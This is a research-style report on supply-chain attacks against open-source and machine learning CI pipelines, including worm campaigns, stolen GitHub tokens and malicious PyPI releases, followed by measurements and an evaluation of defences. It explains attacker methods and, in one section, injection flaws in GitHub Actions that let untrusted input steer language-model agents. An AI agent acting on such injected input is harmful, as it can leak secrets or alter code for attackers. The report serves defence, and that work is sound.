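Mini Shai-Hulud is a family of worms, programs that use what they steal from one victim to reach the next. According to devtake, one version used a stolen GitHub token to add files containing a backdoor to every repository the token could reach, and listed Claude Code's bot as the author. It also altered finished packages on the developer's disk and raised their version numbers, so that the developer would publish the worm with the next npm release.

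In May 2026, the campaign compromised more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI by exploiting weak GitHub Actions pipelines, according to the security company Kaspersky, as reported by IT-Online. Kaspersky attributes it to TeamPCP, the group linked to the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks in March. The victims included the French language model developer Mistral AI, the TanStack web development libraries, and the search engine OpenSearch.

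The same campaign probably compromised two actions that automate the handling of issues and comments, both from the actions-cool project. The Hacker News' *Popular GitHub Action Tags Redirected to Imposter Commit to Steal CI/CD Credentials* (2026) reports that attackers moved every tag of one and 15 tags of the other to code that read credentials from the runner's memory. The code sent the stolen data to a domain that also appeared in the worm's attack on @antv, a group of npm packages. Socket considers the attacks related but has been cautious in explaining how the attackers got in.

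Mistral AI appears to have been an incidental victim. A worm spreads to whatever systems the stolen credentials can access, and the other known victims have little in common with a language model company.

### PyTorch Lightning, 30 April 2026

On 30 April, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, to PyPI. The library handles much of the routine code for training a model, and is made by the company Lightning AI, not the PyTorch project. Lightning AI confirmed the attack in an advisory that OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces.

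The malicious code ran when a program imported the library. It downloaded Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and used it to run an 11.4 MB script that collected cloud and GitHub tokens, browser passwords and files where developers often keep API keys. Daily Security Review's *11 Million Downloads, One Poisoned Version* reports that the library has 11 million monthly downloads, but that Microsoft saw the malware on only a small number of devices.

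Lightning's CI pipeline probably did not build these files. According to Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, the uploads were made with a different version of Python than the project's genuine releases. The release workflow also normally publishes three related packages within seconds of each other, but only `lightning` received the new versions. Snyk found that the project used a long-lived PyPI token, stored as a secret, instead of trusted publishing, and concluded that the attackers almost certainly used that token to upload the files.

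Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* instead blames a compromise of the publisher's account. Socket, which devtake quotes, suspects the attacker used a token limited to one project. That explanation fits best, because someone with access to the whole account could presumably have published all three packages. The attacker may also have controlled a maintainer's GitHub account. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, Socket took the closing of security warnings on the project's GitHub page as a sign that the attacker still had access to one.

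Nobody has shown how the attacker got the token. Lightning AI was still investigating the cause when it last updated its advisory on 12 May. The OSV entry also lists the affected package as `pytorch-lightning`, although Safety found the malicious versions only under `lightning`, so anyone checking a machine should look for both names.

### GhostAction and the trade in stolen accounts

In the GhostAction campaign, attackers use a developer's stolen credentials to add their own workflow to a project, so the attack does not depend on a faulty workflow. A workflow normally has to name each secret it uses, so the attackers read the project's existing workflows to learn the names, then request the same secrets in theirs. They call the new file a security check, and the commit that adds it also starts the workflow.

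GitGuardian (2025) discovered the campaign in September 2025, by which time the attackers had taken 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories through 327 users' accounts. One of the affected projects was FastUUID, a dependency of LiteLLM. The attackers obtained its PyPI token on 2 September but had published nothing with it by 5 September, when PyPI froze the project after a warning from GitGuardian. Attackers intent on reaching AI companies could have used those three days to send malware to LiteLLM's users, so GitGuardian took the inactivity as a sign that FastUUID was not the main target.

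GhostAction returned in August 2026, and its largest wave came on 8 and 9 October. The month is easy to mistake from press reports because *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) described the October wave on 9 November, the day before a different campaign, wfx-loot, began. Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) was published on 9 October, which confirms the earlier date. Aikido's *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories* covers only wfx-loot.

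The table compares these two campaigns with Gheist, a third that used stolen GitHub tokens that autumn. The GhostAction figures come from GitGuardian, as reported in ENTER.CO's *Hackers robaron accesos de GitHub y apuntaron a claves de OpenAI*. The Gheist figures come from Wiz, as reported in Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026), and the wfx-loot figures come from Aikido, as reported in Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026).

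| Campaign | Dates in 2026 | Stolen accounts | Reach | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostAction, main wave | 8–9 October | About 1,900 | More than 30,000 repositories | Attackers sought 3,174 secrets; number obtained unknown |
| Gheist | From mid-September | More than 850 | More than 13,500 planted branches | Workflows ran in private repositories |
| wfx-loot | From 10 November | 4,837 | Test pull requests in 61,764 repositories | Malware ran and sent out credentials in more than 1,800 repositories |

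Two of the accounts in the October wave belonged to the developers henrywoo and kitao. Henrywoo owned the language model projects pyllama and chatllama, and could also write to Uber's database driver, athenadriver, as its original author. Kitao owned pyxel, a game engine. According to Poireault, the attackers added their workflow even to repositories that had been inactive for a decade, which suggests that a program went through everything each account could change, and that pyllama and chatllama were hit because of who owned them. By 9 October, Socket had found no malicious releases on PyPI or on crates.io, the package index for the Rust language.

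In July, GitHub began holding suspicious workflow runs, with mixed results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* reports that every Gheist run Wiz examined in a public repository stayed on hold. The hold does not cover private repositories, where Gheist's workflows did run. GitHub's approval controls also stopped most of GhostAction's runs in August and September, though attackers obtained 26 secrets from 13 repositories. GitHub did not begin blocking the new workflow until 9 October, after it had run in some projects. Attackers obtained nothing in the waves of 10 and 12 October.

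The campaigns overlap because several groups use the same stolen accounts. Wiz traced some of Gheist's tokens to the March compromise of Trivy, a security scanner, so a project that ran Trivy in March could lose its secrets in November. Accounts that GhostAction had used were more likely to turn up in wfx-loot, and in more than 100 repositories the November attackers put their code into workflow files that GhostAction had left behind, but Aikido thinks different people ran the two campaigns.

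Replacing those secrets may not be enough, because the wfx-loot program also changed settings in victims' cloud accounts. On Microsoft Azure, for example, it added a permission that lets workflows in the compromised repository log in even after the owner has replaced every token.

### Abandoned research repositories

Machine learning research leaves behind many repositories that nobody maintains. For example, a doctoral student might publish the code for a paper with a workflow that fetches data using the laboratory's cloud key and uploads the model using a Hugging Face token. After the student graduates and stops maintaining the repository, both credentials may work for years if nobody revokes them.

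Inactivity does little to protect a repository from an attack like GhostAction. GitHub turns off scheduled workflows in a public repository after 60 days without activity, but the attackers' workflow ran when they pushed it. They needed only a working credential for the owner's account, and the owner might still use that account every day for other projects.

The October version of GhostAction also searched each repository's full history for cloud keys and for keys to Anthropic, OpenAI and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. It could therefore find keys that people had committed by mistake years earlier and then deleted but never revoked. Nobody has published how many of the old repositories contained keys that still worked, so the size of the risk is unknown.

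Neglect also makes the damage last longer. By 5 October, owners had cleaned up only 124 of the 772 repositories affected in August and September. In 92 cases, the workflow from 2025 was still there, so the attackers only had to point it at a new server.

The actions-cool attack resumed in a similar way. GitHub had disabled the two actions on 18 May, but they came back online on 16 September with the malicious code still in place, according to SC Media's *Compromised GitHub Actions re-enabled, posing supply chain risks*. Workflows that called them by tag began running it again. Such workflows usually run daily or whenever someone opens an issue, so many probably ran the code within a day. A research group that had forgotten about such a workflow would have had no reason to check it. GitHub then disabled the actions again.

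### Preferred targets or ordinary victims

Some writers believe that attackers now single out machine learning. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook counts the attack on PyTorch Lightning as the third prominent one on AI developers through PyPI in six weeks. The first was on LiteLLM and the second was on Xinference, a tool for running models. Attackers took over an Xinference maintainer's account and added a credential stealer to the package on 22 April. Daily Security Review suggests that attackers target machine learning developers because they often install packages on machines that hold cloud keys, which their code needs to read data from cloud storage or use a cloud company's training service. The attackers' search lists also include AI services by name.

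But a list of AI victims cannot show that the attackers preferred AI targets without their other victims for comparison. In *PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 / 2.6.3 Compromised on PyPI*, NewMaxx (2026) labels the Lightning attack "Mini Shai-Hulud". According to Kaspersky, the same campaign also hit TanStack and OpenSearch in May. That looks more like a group using whatever access it had than a campaign against AI.

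The search lists are also weak evidence, because adding OpenAI keys to a program that already looks for fifty kinds of credential takes almost no effort. In GhostAction's August and September waves, the most sought-after credentials included 446 SSH keys and 218 Azure credentials, while AI provider keys were at the bottom of GitGuardian's list. OpenAI keys were similarly uncommon in the data stolen through Trivy.

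Both readings may be right about different stages of an attack. Attackers seem to collect credentials from anyone they can reach, without singling out machine learning projects. Someone with thousands of stolen credentials then has to decide which ones to use, and a publishing token for a popular AI library is attractive. The attacks on LiteLLM, Xinference and Lightning could reflect a preference for AI libraries, but the libraries' popularity alone could also explain them. The unused FastUUID token also shows that at least one group passed up an easy route to AI developers. A fair test would compare the stolen publishing tokens that attackers used with those they ignored, but no such comparison is public.

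Machine learning projects could also suffer more even if attackers don't target them. A library that needs dozens of other packages gives a worm more ways in than one that needs a few. A thief can run up a large bill with a stolen model API key within hours, whereas a stolen database password is useful only to someone who can reach the database. These are good reasons to expect greater losses, but none of the investigators broke down the damage by type of project.

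## Measurements of machine learning pipelines and ordinary ones

The record of attacks cannot show whether machine learning repositories carry more risk than ordinary ones, because nobody knows how many projects of each kind the attackers tried. Researchers can measure the pipelines instead. If machine learning projects have larger pipelines, or configure them less carefully, an attacker who tries every repository should get into a larger share of them than of ordinary projects. Several groups have studied build times and structure, but the only surveys of security settings cover AI repositories and repositories in general separately.

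### Build times

The most direct comparison comes from Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues (2024), in *How do Machine Learning Projects use Continuous Integration Practices*. They collected 93 machine learning projects and 92 others, all using GitHub Actions, each with at least 100 CI runs and six months of history. They then compared the typical length of a successful run:

| Project size (lines of code) | Machine learning projects | Other projects | Median run, machine learning | Median run, others | Statistically significant |
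|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | 8 | 14 | 10.3 min | 0.8 min | Yes |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 44 | 38 | 13.0 min | 5.5 min | Yes |
| Over 100,000 | 41 | 40 | 21.4 min | 17.4 min | No |

The most striking ratio, in the top row, is based on only 22 projects, so the middle row is better evidence. Bernardo and colleagues found that machine learning projects were slower even among medium-sized projects in similar types of language. The use of Python therefore does not seem to fully explain the gap, although it was the main language of 48 machine learning projects and only 13 of the others. They suspect that heavy data processing and tests of many model configurations slow the machine learning projects down, but they did not measure either.

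The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to machine learning. After filtering an older list of projects, the researchers had 87 machine learning projects but only 20 others, so they added 72 ordinary projects from the most popular on GitHub. As a result, the ordinary projects are older (a median of 8.4 years against 5.7) and have far more contributors (387 against 102). Projects with that many developers may have put more work into making their tests fast. The classification is also debatable, since the researchers count pandas, a general data analysis library, as machine learning.

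Longer runs give an attacker little direct help. They keep a job token valid for a few more minutes, but a program can steal credentials in seconds. The maintainers' response to slow runs matters more, because they may share caches or reuse machines, as PyTorch's developers did. Bernardo and colleagues found that builds kept getting longer in 75% of small machine learning projects but only 51% of large ones. They suggest that caching and parallel jobs explain the difference, but they did not check which projects used caches. Among ordinary projects, builds kept getting longer in 36% of small ones and 65% of large ones.

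They also read the discussions in 719 pull requests. In the machine learning projects, the third most common CI topic was whether a failed test was related to the proposed change. That topic ranked eighth in the other projects. Developers who often see unrelated failures have less reason to investigate a strange one, so a compromise could go unnoticed for longer. This is a plausible effect of unreliable tests, but nobody has measured it.

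The follow-up, *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 155 practitioners from 47 machine learning projects. Three quarters expected machine learning projects to have longer builds. Their reasons included model training, large amounts of data, computing needs, and the difficulty of managing dependencies. Data and dependencies also bring in outside material, so the answers are consistent with a larger attack surface. But the survey included no developers from other kinds of project for comparison, and it recorded opinions about pipelines rather than what the pipelines contained.

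### Jobs, matrices and workflow files

Earlier work gives little evidence that machine learning projects automate more than other projects. *Characterizing the Usage of CI Tools in ML Projects* (Rzig, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) compared about 4,000 projects of each kind. According to Bernardo and colleagues, it found a CI service in 37% of the machine learning projects and 45% of the others. Much of that work concerned Travis CI, which GitHub Actions has since overtaken. A project without a pipeline cannot lose credentials through one, but its maintainers may publish from a laptop instead.

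*Empirical Analysis on CI/CD Pipeline Evolution in Machine Learning Projects* (Houerbi, Rzig and colleagues, 2024) examines how developers change these pipelines. Of the commits studied, 61.8% changed the rules for building the project. Some developers also kept outdated settings and listed dependencies directly in the CI configuration. A tool that reads only the project's ordinary dependency list would miss packages listed only in the CI configuration.

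The newest study, *Characterizing and Predicting the Longest CI Builds in Machine Learning Projects* (Huang, da Costa and colleagues, 2026), cites a 2024 paper by Bernardo and colleagues for the claim that machine learning workflows are often more complex than others. The 2024 paper does not contain that result. Bernardo and colleagues found a wider range of CI topics in machine learning discussions, but they did not count jobs, matrix combinations or outside actions.

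Huang and colleagues counted jobs and matrix sizes, but only in machine learning projects. They examined 269,930 runs from 289 workflows in 107 projects. The longest 18% of runs lasted at least 39 minutes each and took 80% of the total time. Of these long runs, 39% failed. Their workflows defined 9.5 jobs on average, compared with 2.7 for the other runs, and the jobs depended much more heavily on each other.

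The pattern was less clear for build matrices. The largest matrix in a workflow averaged 20.4 combinations for the longest runs and 5.7 for the rest, yet Huang and colleagues classed the effect as negligible. Their measure divides the gap between the averages by the typical spread of the values. A gap of 14.7 is negligible by this measure only if the spread is above 73, so a few enormous matrices, unlike those in a typical machine learning project, must be pulling up the averages.

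Run times also differed greatly by type of machine learning project. Frameworks and other infrastructure, the libraries on which many projects depend, produced 98% of the longest runs. Their median run took 11 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for applications that use existing libraries. Any extra risk from long, complicated pipelines probably applies to the frameworks rather than to machine learning as a whole.

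Only 11 of the 289 workflows had GPU work as their main purpose, while 66 were for one operating system, compiler or processor. This is fewer GPU workflows than the incidents at PyTorch might suggest, although the researchers may have classed some workflows with GPU jobs as testing. They also left out workflows that run only on a schedule or when a maintainer publishes a release. Such workflows often hold the most valuable credentials.

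Counts of workflow files give a rough comparison with other software:

| Repositories | Workflow files per repository |
|---|---|
| 338,812 public repositories with GitHub Actions and at least 10 stars | 2.5 |
| Huang and colleagues' 107 machine learning projects, CI workflows only | 2.7 |
| About 30,000 popular repositories that Kaspersky scanned | 4.3 |
| 388 very popular repositories from large technology companies | 7.0 |

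Each average is a study's total number of workflows divided by its number of repositories. The machine learning figure excludes workflows for other tasks, so the true number is higher. But popularity seems to affect the number of workflows considerably, and nobody can tell whether machine learning projects have more workflows than their peers without accounting for it.

Most of this evidence also predates the current AI industry. The projects come largely from a list that other researchers compiled in 2020, which lacks the many language model tools created since. Only one of Huang and colleagues' 107 projects mainly calls outside AI services. These studies therefore barely cover projects like LiteLLM, the target of two of the most serious attacks.

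### Weak settings in AI repositories and in others

The main figures for security settings in AI repositories come from Mitiga's *Inside the AI Supply Chain* (March 2026). The security company examined 10,000 public repositories, chosen by GitHub topics such as "pytorch" and "llm", and found at least one critical or high-severity problem in 70% of them.

There are several surveys of repositories in general:

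- Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows*, examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories. Their results are now mainly of historical interest.
- Kubo, Kanei and colleagues, in *Action Required* (2026), checked the 338,812 public repositories in the table above for five practices that GitHub recommends.
- Kaspersky's *Potential Threat* (2026) covers about 130,000 pipelines. The company found nothing to question in only 10% of the repositories.

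Side by side, the figures look as if they should answer the question:

| Weakness | AI repositories (Mitiga) | Repositories or workflows in general |
|---|---|---|
| Unpinned actions | 68.4% | 83.8% of repositories that use third-party actions, or 57.7% of all repositories (Kubo and colleagues) |
| Over-powerful job tokens | 42.7% | 99.8% of workflows in 2022 (Koishybayev and colleagues) |
| Script injection | 34.1% | 47.1% of repositories whose steps use data from the triggering event, or 6.1% of all repositories (Kubo and colleagues) |
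| Unsafe triggers | 27.2% | 23.7% of workflows in 2022, by a different definition (Koishybayev and colleagues) |
| Any severe problem | 70% | About 3% of repositories at most (Kaspersky) |

But subtracting one column from the other does not give a meaningful comparison, because the result depends on which repositories are included in the total. Kubo and colleagues leave out repositories to which a practice does not apply, which gives higher failure rates than counting the same failures as a share of all their repositories. Depending on the method, AI repositories come out 15 points better than others or 11 points worse for unpinned actions. For injection, they look either somewhat safer than the rest or more than five times as bad.

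Mitiga does not explain how it arrived at its total of 10,000 repositories. Kubo and colleagues found workflows in only about a fifth of the repositories in their source data, and Huang and colleagues found them in 37% of active machine learning projects. A sample chosen by topic alone would therefore be very unlikely to have unpinned actions in 68.4% of its repositories, as Mitiga's did, so Mitiga presumably kept only repositories with workflows. It also does not name its scanner, give the scanner's rules, or report how often a manual check confirmed the findings.

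Definitions also differ. Kubo and colleagues count a movable tag as pinned when GitHub has verified the action's creator, and they ignore GitHub's own actions. Mitiga's headline is about third-party actions, yet its example of dangerous practice is GitHub's own checkout action with a version tag. If its scanner counted such uses, almost any workflow could fail. The two figures for triggers are similar but measure different things. Koishybayev and colleagues counted workflows that a pull request could start and that used the repository's code. This count includes ordinary tests that run with a read-only token. Mitiga looked for workflows that run strangers' code with extra rights.

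Tokens with excessive permissions are especially hard to count from outside. If a workflow relies on the repository's default permissions, only people with access to the settings can see what they are. Survey dates also matter. Huang and Lin's *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows* compared the same 18,938 workflows in December 2022 and September 2024, and found that the share without any stated permissions fell from 84.7% to 74.9%. Comparing Mitiga's 2026 figure with one from 2022 would therefore make improvements that other projects have also made look specific to AI projects.

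Huang and Lin found 102 possible injection faults in 2022 and 114 in 2024, a difference that is not statistically significant. The 2024 faults affected 101 workflows, about 0.5% of the total. Kubo and colleagues report injection figures many times higher, partly because they count any event data in a command, even values that cannot carry a command, such as a pull request's number.

Severity labels vary even more. Only 0.4% of Kaspersky's roughly 250,000 findings, or about 1,000, were high risk, so they affected at most about 3% of the 30,000 repositories. Kaspersky found only eight repositories with critical flaws that could have led to a supply-chain compromise. AI repositories are unlikely to be twenty times as dangerous as other popular ones, so the two companies must define severe problems differently. Both sell security products and have a commercial interest in finding problems, although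 Kaspersky says that most of its findings are not vulnerabilities in themselves.

Kubo and colleagues' statistical analysis offers some indirect evidence. Each additional workflow file was associated with nearly 3% lower odds that a repository pinned all its third-party actions, and ten more files with odds about a quarter lower. The odds that a repository avoided injection fell at a similar rate. Part of this is arithmetic, since one bad file is enough for a repository to fail. Popularity, measured in stars, made almost no difference. So if machine learning frameworks have more workflows than other projects, a larger share of them should contain a mistake, even if their maintainers are just as careful.

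### How far scanners disagree

Even a survey with clear totals depends heavily on its scanner. In the comparison already mentioned, Fares and colleagues ran nine scanners on the same 2,722 workflows, from repositories belonging to companies such as Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA. These are the shares of workflows in which five of the scanners found each problem:

| Scanner | Unpinned dependency | Excessive permissions | Injection | Privileged trigger |
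|---|---|---|---|---|
| actionlint | Not checked | 0.9% | 0.8% | Not checked |
| poutine | 0% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| scorecard | 80.0% | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| semgrep | Not checked | Not checked | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| zizmor | 35.2% | 38.4% | 15.9% | 6.8% |

The total numbers of findings vary even more widely, from 5 to 1,778 for injection and from 0 to 11,347 for unpinned dependencies.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each scanner's developers chose to report. zizmor flags almost any value inserted where the runner may execute it, while poutine reports narrower patterns that an attacker is more likely to be able to exploit. For pinning, scorecard also counts packages that a workflow installs, while poutine looks only for actions that themselves call unpinned actions. Three other scanners check only pinning and flagged between 60% and 79% of workflows. One of them, scharf, also counts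 commented-out lines, which never run.

The zizmor rule for privileged triggers flags every workflow that uses one, while the scorecard and semgrep rules flag only those that also fetch the contributor's code. On the same files, the zizmor rule therefore flags about 17 times as many workflows as the other two. Surveying AI repositories with zizmor and ordinary ones with scorecard would show a large difference even if the two sets of projects were identical.

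Scanners are still useful to maintainers, who can judge each warning themselves, and zizmor flagged the line that later let an attacker into elementary-data. Comparing groups is harder because both must be scanned with the same tool, version and settings. A scan of the default branch also misses faulty workflows left unfixed on older branches, as at Nx.

### What extra components could add

Without good measurements, a simple calculation can show how much a pipeline's size might matter. Suppose a project uses *n* outside components, such as actions, packages and base images, and attackers compromise each one in a given year with probability *p*. The chance that all of them stay safe is (1−*p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one compromise is 1−(1−*p*)^*n*.

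If *p* is 0.1%, the result is about 1% for 10 components and 3.9% for 40. Ten is a realistic order of magnitude for actions alone, since Kubo and colleagues' repositories call actions about ten times each on average, though often the same action more than once. Python packages can make the number of components much higher. With the dependency counts that Gao and colleagues reported, the formula gives 1.4% for requests, which has 14 dependencies, and 26% for Hugging Face's Transformers, which has 305.

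A compromise harms the project only if a job downloads the bad version while it is available. Suppose that is three hours, at a random time of day. A job that runs once a day has a 3 in 24, or one in eight, chance of starting within those hours. An hourly job is certain to. Combining the two calculations gives the yearly chance that a project runs malicious code:

| Outside components | One run a day | One run an hour |
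|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12% | 1.0% |
| 40 | 0.50% | 3.9% |

In this example, how often a project runs its pipeline matters more than how many components it has. A project with 10 components and hourly runs is twice as likely to be hit as one with 40 components and daily runs. A machine learning project that tests less often because GPUs are expensive could therefore offset some of the risk from its many dependencies. Bernardo and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of project in the share of days with commits, so there is no sign that machine learning projects run their pipelines on more days.

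The result also depends on how long the attack lasts. LiteLLM estimated that the attack through its March releases lasted 40 minutes. A daily job would have a 1 in 36 chance of running in that window, and an hourly job would have a 2 in 3 chance. The fake torchtriton package was available for about five days, so both jobs would have run during that time.

The calculation assumes that all components are equally likely targets, that attacks on them are independent, that every run downloads the newest version of every component, and that each component is attacked at most once a year. The 0.1% is only an illustration, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the real rate.

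The least realistic assumption is that compromises are independent. The attackers who took over Trivy changed the scanner and two related actions on the same day, and worms spread from one package to the next. At the same average rate, this clustering makes a project less likely to have any compromise in a given year, but makes the years with compromises much worse. Pinning violates a different assumption and lowers the project's risk, because a pinned job does not fetch a new malicious version.

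As with build matrices, *n* has to count outside suppliers, not jobs. The result is the chance of running bad code. Whether that code does serious damage depends on the credentials the job can access, and no study has counted those credentials separately for machine learning projects.

### AI-assisted actions

AI-assisted actions are a fast-growing kind of outside component. They call a language model to sort bug reports, review changes or edit code, so a project that adopts one relies on the action's owner and usually on a model provider. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 1,033 candidate actions. Of these, 732 used a language model, and 160 could also act on its output, such as by editing files or running commands. Only 21 had an explicit setting for who may use them. Workflow authors can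 add such a restriction, so actions without the setting are not necessarily open to everyone.

Wang and colleagues then checked 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories that used these actions. They confirmed 496 exploitable vulnerabilities, about one for every 27 workflows, of which 343 were previously unknown. Ruan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Heimdallr*, reported 802 vulnerable workflows to the maintainers of 759 repositories and had received 71 acknowledgments by May. The two sets may overlap. Both groups looked for workflows with language models in any kind of project, so their counts can include web frameworks that use an AI reviewer as well as machine learning libraries. If machine learning developers adopt these tools sooner than others, their repositories will have more of these faults, but neither group compared machine learning repositories with other repositories.

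### The missing comparison

A fair test would pair each machine learning repository with an ordinary one that has a similar number of workflow files, recent activity and type of owner. Kubo and colleagues found that all three are associated with differences in security practice. Researchers would then run the same scanner on both groups on the same day, report results for the same kinds of repository, and check by hand which findings an attacker could use.

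Researchers comparing machine learning pipelines with ordinary ones would also have to count self-hosted runners and stored credentials, the two features people cite most often when they claim that machine learning is different. Outsiders can do at least part of this from public workflow files and logs, as Khan and Stawinski did for runners and the GhostAction attackers did for credentials.

Nobody has yet published a study that scans the workflows of machine learning projects and ordinary ones and compares the results, though the scanning would be easy. Bernardo and colleagues found 1,053 active projects with workflows in their starting lists, split almost evenly between the two kinds. At the speed Fares and colleagues measured for zizmor, a laptop could scan them all in well under an hour, even with seven workflows per project. Checking the findings by hand would take far longer, and the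 lists would need newer projects such as LiteLLM.

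## Which defences would have stopped each incident

The published incidents provide a way to test the usual advice for protecting machine learning pipelines, though they cannot show how often those pipelines fail. The table shows whether each of eight defences would have stopped or limited the attack in each of eight cases, assuming the defence was already in place and correctly set up. "Stopped" means the attack would have failed in the form it took, though the attacker might have found another way. "Limited" means the defence would have reduced the damage or made the attack harder.

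Most of the verdicts concern the pipeline that the attackers entered, or, for tj-actions, the pipelines that called the action. The torchtriton incident counts as an attack on developers' machines. A waiting period mainly protects people who download a release.

| Incident | Pinning by hash | Read-only job token | Separate release environment | Ephemeral runner | Short-lived publishing identity | Approval rules | Waiting period | Limits on outgoing connections |
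|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | Stopped | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limited | Limited |
| PyTorch's test machines, 2023 | No effect | Limited | Limited | Stopped | Limited | Stopped | No effect | No effect |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | No effect | No effect | Stopped | No effect | Limited | Limited | Stopped | Limited |
| tj-actions, 2025 | Stopped | Limited | Limited | No effect | Limited | No effect | No effect | Limited |
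| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stopped | No effect | Stopped | No effect | Stopped | No effect | Stopped | Stopped |
| elementary-data, April 2026 | No effect | Stopped | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stopped | Limited | No effect |
| GhostAction, 2025 to 2026 | No effect | No effect | Limited | No effect | Limited | Limited | No effect | Stopped |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limited | Limited | Limited |

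Five of the eight defences would have stopped the March attack on LiteLLM, but none would clearly have stopped the October one. In October the attacker had an owner's token, and the most reliable way to prevent that attack would have been to revoke the leaked master key in May.

### Pinning

Pinning works when attackers change a component that a project already uses, as happened with tj-actions. It doesn't stop attackers who submit their own code in a pull request or use a stolen account. At Ultralytics, the fault was in the company's own shared action. A workflow pinned to the version with the August fix would have stayed safe only if nobody updated the pin after the fault returned ten days later.

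Pinning an action to a hash fixes the action's own code but not what that code downloads. In its plans for 2026, GitHub (2026) conceded that hashes are hard to manage at scale. Its new lockfile also fixes the actions that an action calls, but not the files it downloads from elsewhere. In *Time for Actions*, Chaiwut and Nikiforakis collected 23,757 actions from GitHub's marketplace over four months and found 732 that referred to unreachable hosts, dead links or domains open to misuse. If an action downloads a program from an expired domain, whoever buys the domain can supply the program without changing the action's hash.

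Pinning an action also blocks improvements to it. When GitHub's checkout action began refusing code from forks in June 2026, GitHub planned to add the same protection to older versions. It said that workflows using a movable tag such as v4 would get the change automatically, but those pinned to a hash or an exact version would have to upgrade. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reported that the change reaches pipelines pinned to an earlier release, but this is true only of pipelines that use a movable tag. Projects that had followed the advice on pinning therefore kept the riskier behaviour until someone updated them.

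### Job tokens and Granite

A read-only token would have stopped the elementary-data attack, because the attacker used the comment workflow's write access to create the malicious commit and start the release. At PyTorch, it would have confined the researchers to the test machines. It would not have stopped the Ultralytics attack, because GitHub then gave even read-only jobs a credential that could write to the cache.

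GitHub sets the token's permissions for a whole job, so every step gets the permissions that any step in the job needs. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) gives the example of a job that checks documentation formatting. One step lists the changed files and only needs to read pull requests. A later step posts comments, which requires write access, so the first step gets write access too. An attacker who took over the action that lists the files could use it to approve pull requests.

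Their system, Granite, gives each step its own permissions:

1. When a job arrives, Granite hands the job token to a controller, a program in a separate container that the steps cannot enter.
2. Before each step, the controller issues a temporary identifier, which the step receives in place of the token.
3. The step's requests to GitHub go through the controller, which works out the permission each one needs and compares it with the step's policy.
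4. The controller replaces the identifier with the real token in permitted requests and forwards them. It refuses the others.
5. When the step ends, its identifier stops working.

Developers can create the policy by running the workflow with trusted versions of its actions while Granite records what each step does. They then have to review the policy, because if an action misused a permission during those runs, the policy would allow that misuse.

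Moazen and colleagues examined 12,915 jobs from popular repositories and classed 46.3% as having excessive permissions, meaning that at least one step could use a permission that only another step needed. Some of this excess is harmless. When they ran 39 jobs under Granite, 38 had excessive permissions by a similar definition, but only 14 did when permission to read public data wasn't counted.

The tests of Granite itself are more convincing. The researchers carried out ten attacks that worked on GitHub's ordinary runner, and Granite blocked all of them. On average, only one of a job's six steps needed the write access that all six had, so Granite removed it from about 83% of the steps. Steps took 7.9% longer on average with Granite. Of 48 jobs tested for compatibility, eight failed with or without Granite, and one failed only with Granite, because the job needed a kind of Docker access that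 Granite blocks by design.

Granite runs only on self-hosted runners, which many machine learning projects already have for their GPUs. Nearly all the delay it adds comes from relaying network traffic, so it should slow a long GPU computation by much less than 7.9%, although the researchers did not report a GPU test. The larger drawback is that Granite controls only the job token. It would not have kept LiteLLM's PyPI token from Trivy in March, and a malicious step can still alter files that a later step publishes.

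### Release environments and publishing identities

For Ultralytics, a separate release environment would have helped only if it had its own cache. At elementary-data, the comment and release workflows were already separate, but the attacker could start the release workflow from the comment workflow. Separating workflows therefore has to include restricting who can start a release and from which branch.

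GitHub's plans for 2026 include secrets tied to a particular branch or workflow, so that a new or altered workflow would not receive them. That would address the method used in GhostAction, where attackers added a workflow that referenced existing secrets by name.

Ephemeral runners would have stopped only the attack on PyTorch, which depended on a program surviving from one job to the next. In the other incidents, the malicious code finished its work within one job or moved through the cache, which a fresh machine also restores. Ephemeral runners are still important for projects with self-hosted GPU machines, because those projects have the same weakness as PyTorch did.

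GitHub's *Securing the open source supply chain across GitHub* describes a pattern in which attackers steal secrets and then publish malicious packages from their own machines. The March attack on LiteLLM and the second wave at Ultralytics fit this pattern, and short-lived publishing identities work well against it. They failed in the October attack on LiteLLM because the attacker ran the project's real release workflow.

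npm, the JavaScript package index that GitHub owns, now offers a stronger arrangement called staged publishing. According to InfoQ, npm holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, which the workflow never has. A similar rule on PyPI would probably have held back LiteLLM's October release, since the attacker is known to have had GitHub tokens but not the maintainers' PyPI logins. It would not have stopped Ultralytics' second malicious version, because the chief executive started that release himself and would presumably have approved it.

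### Approval rules

Since 2023, GitHub has let projects bar the person who starts a release from approving it (GitHub, *Actions*, 2023). This prevents someone with one stolen account from both starting and approving a release, but LiteLLM's attacker had several accounts. An owner's token might also have overridden even the older office-device rule.

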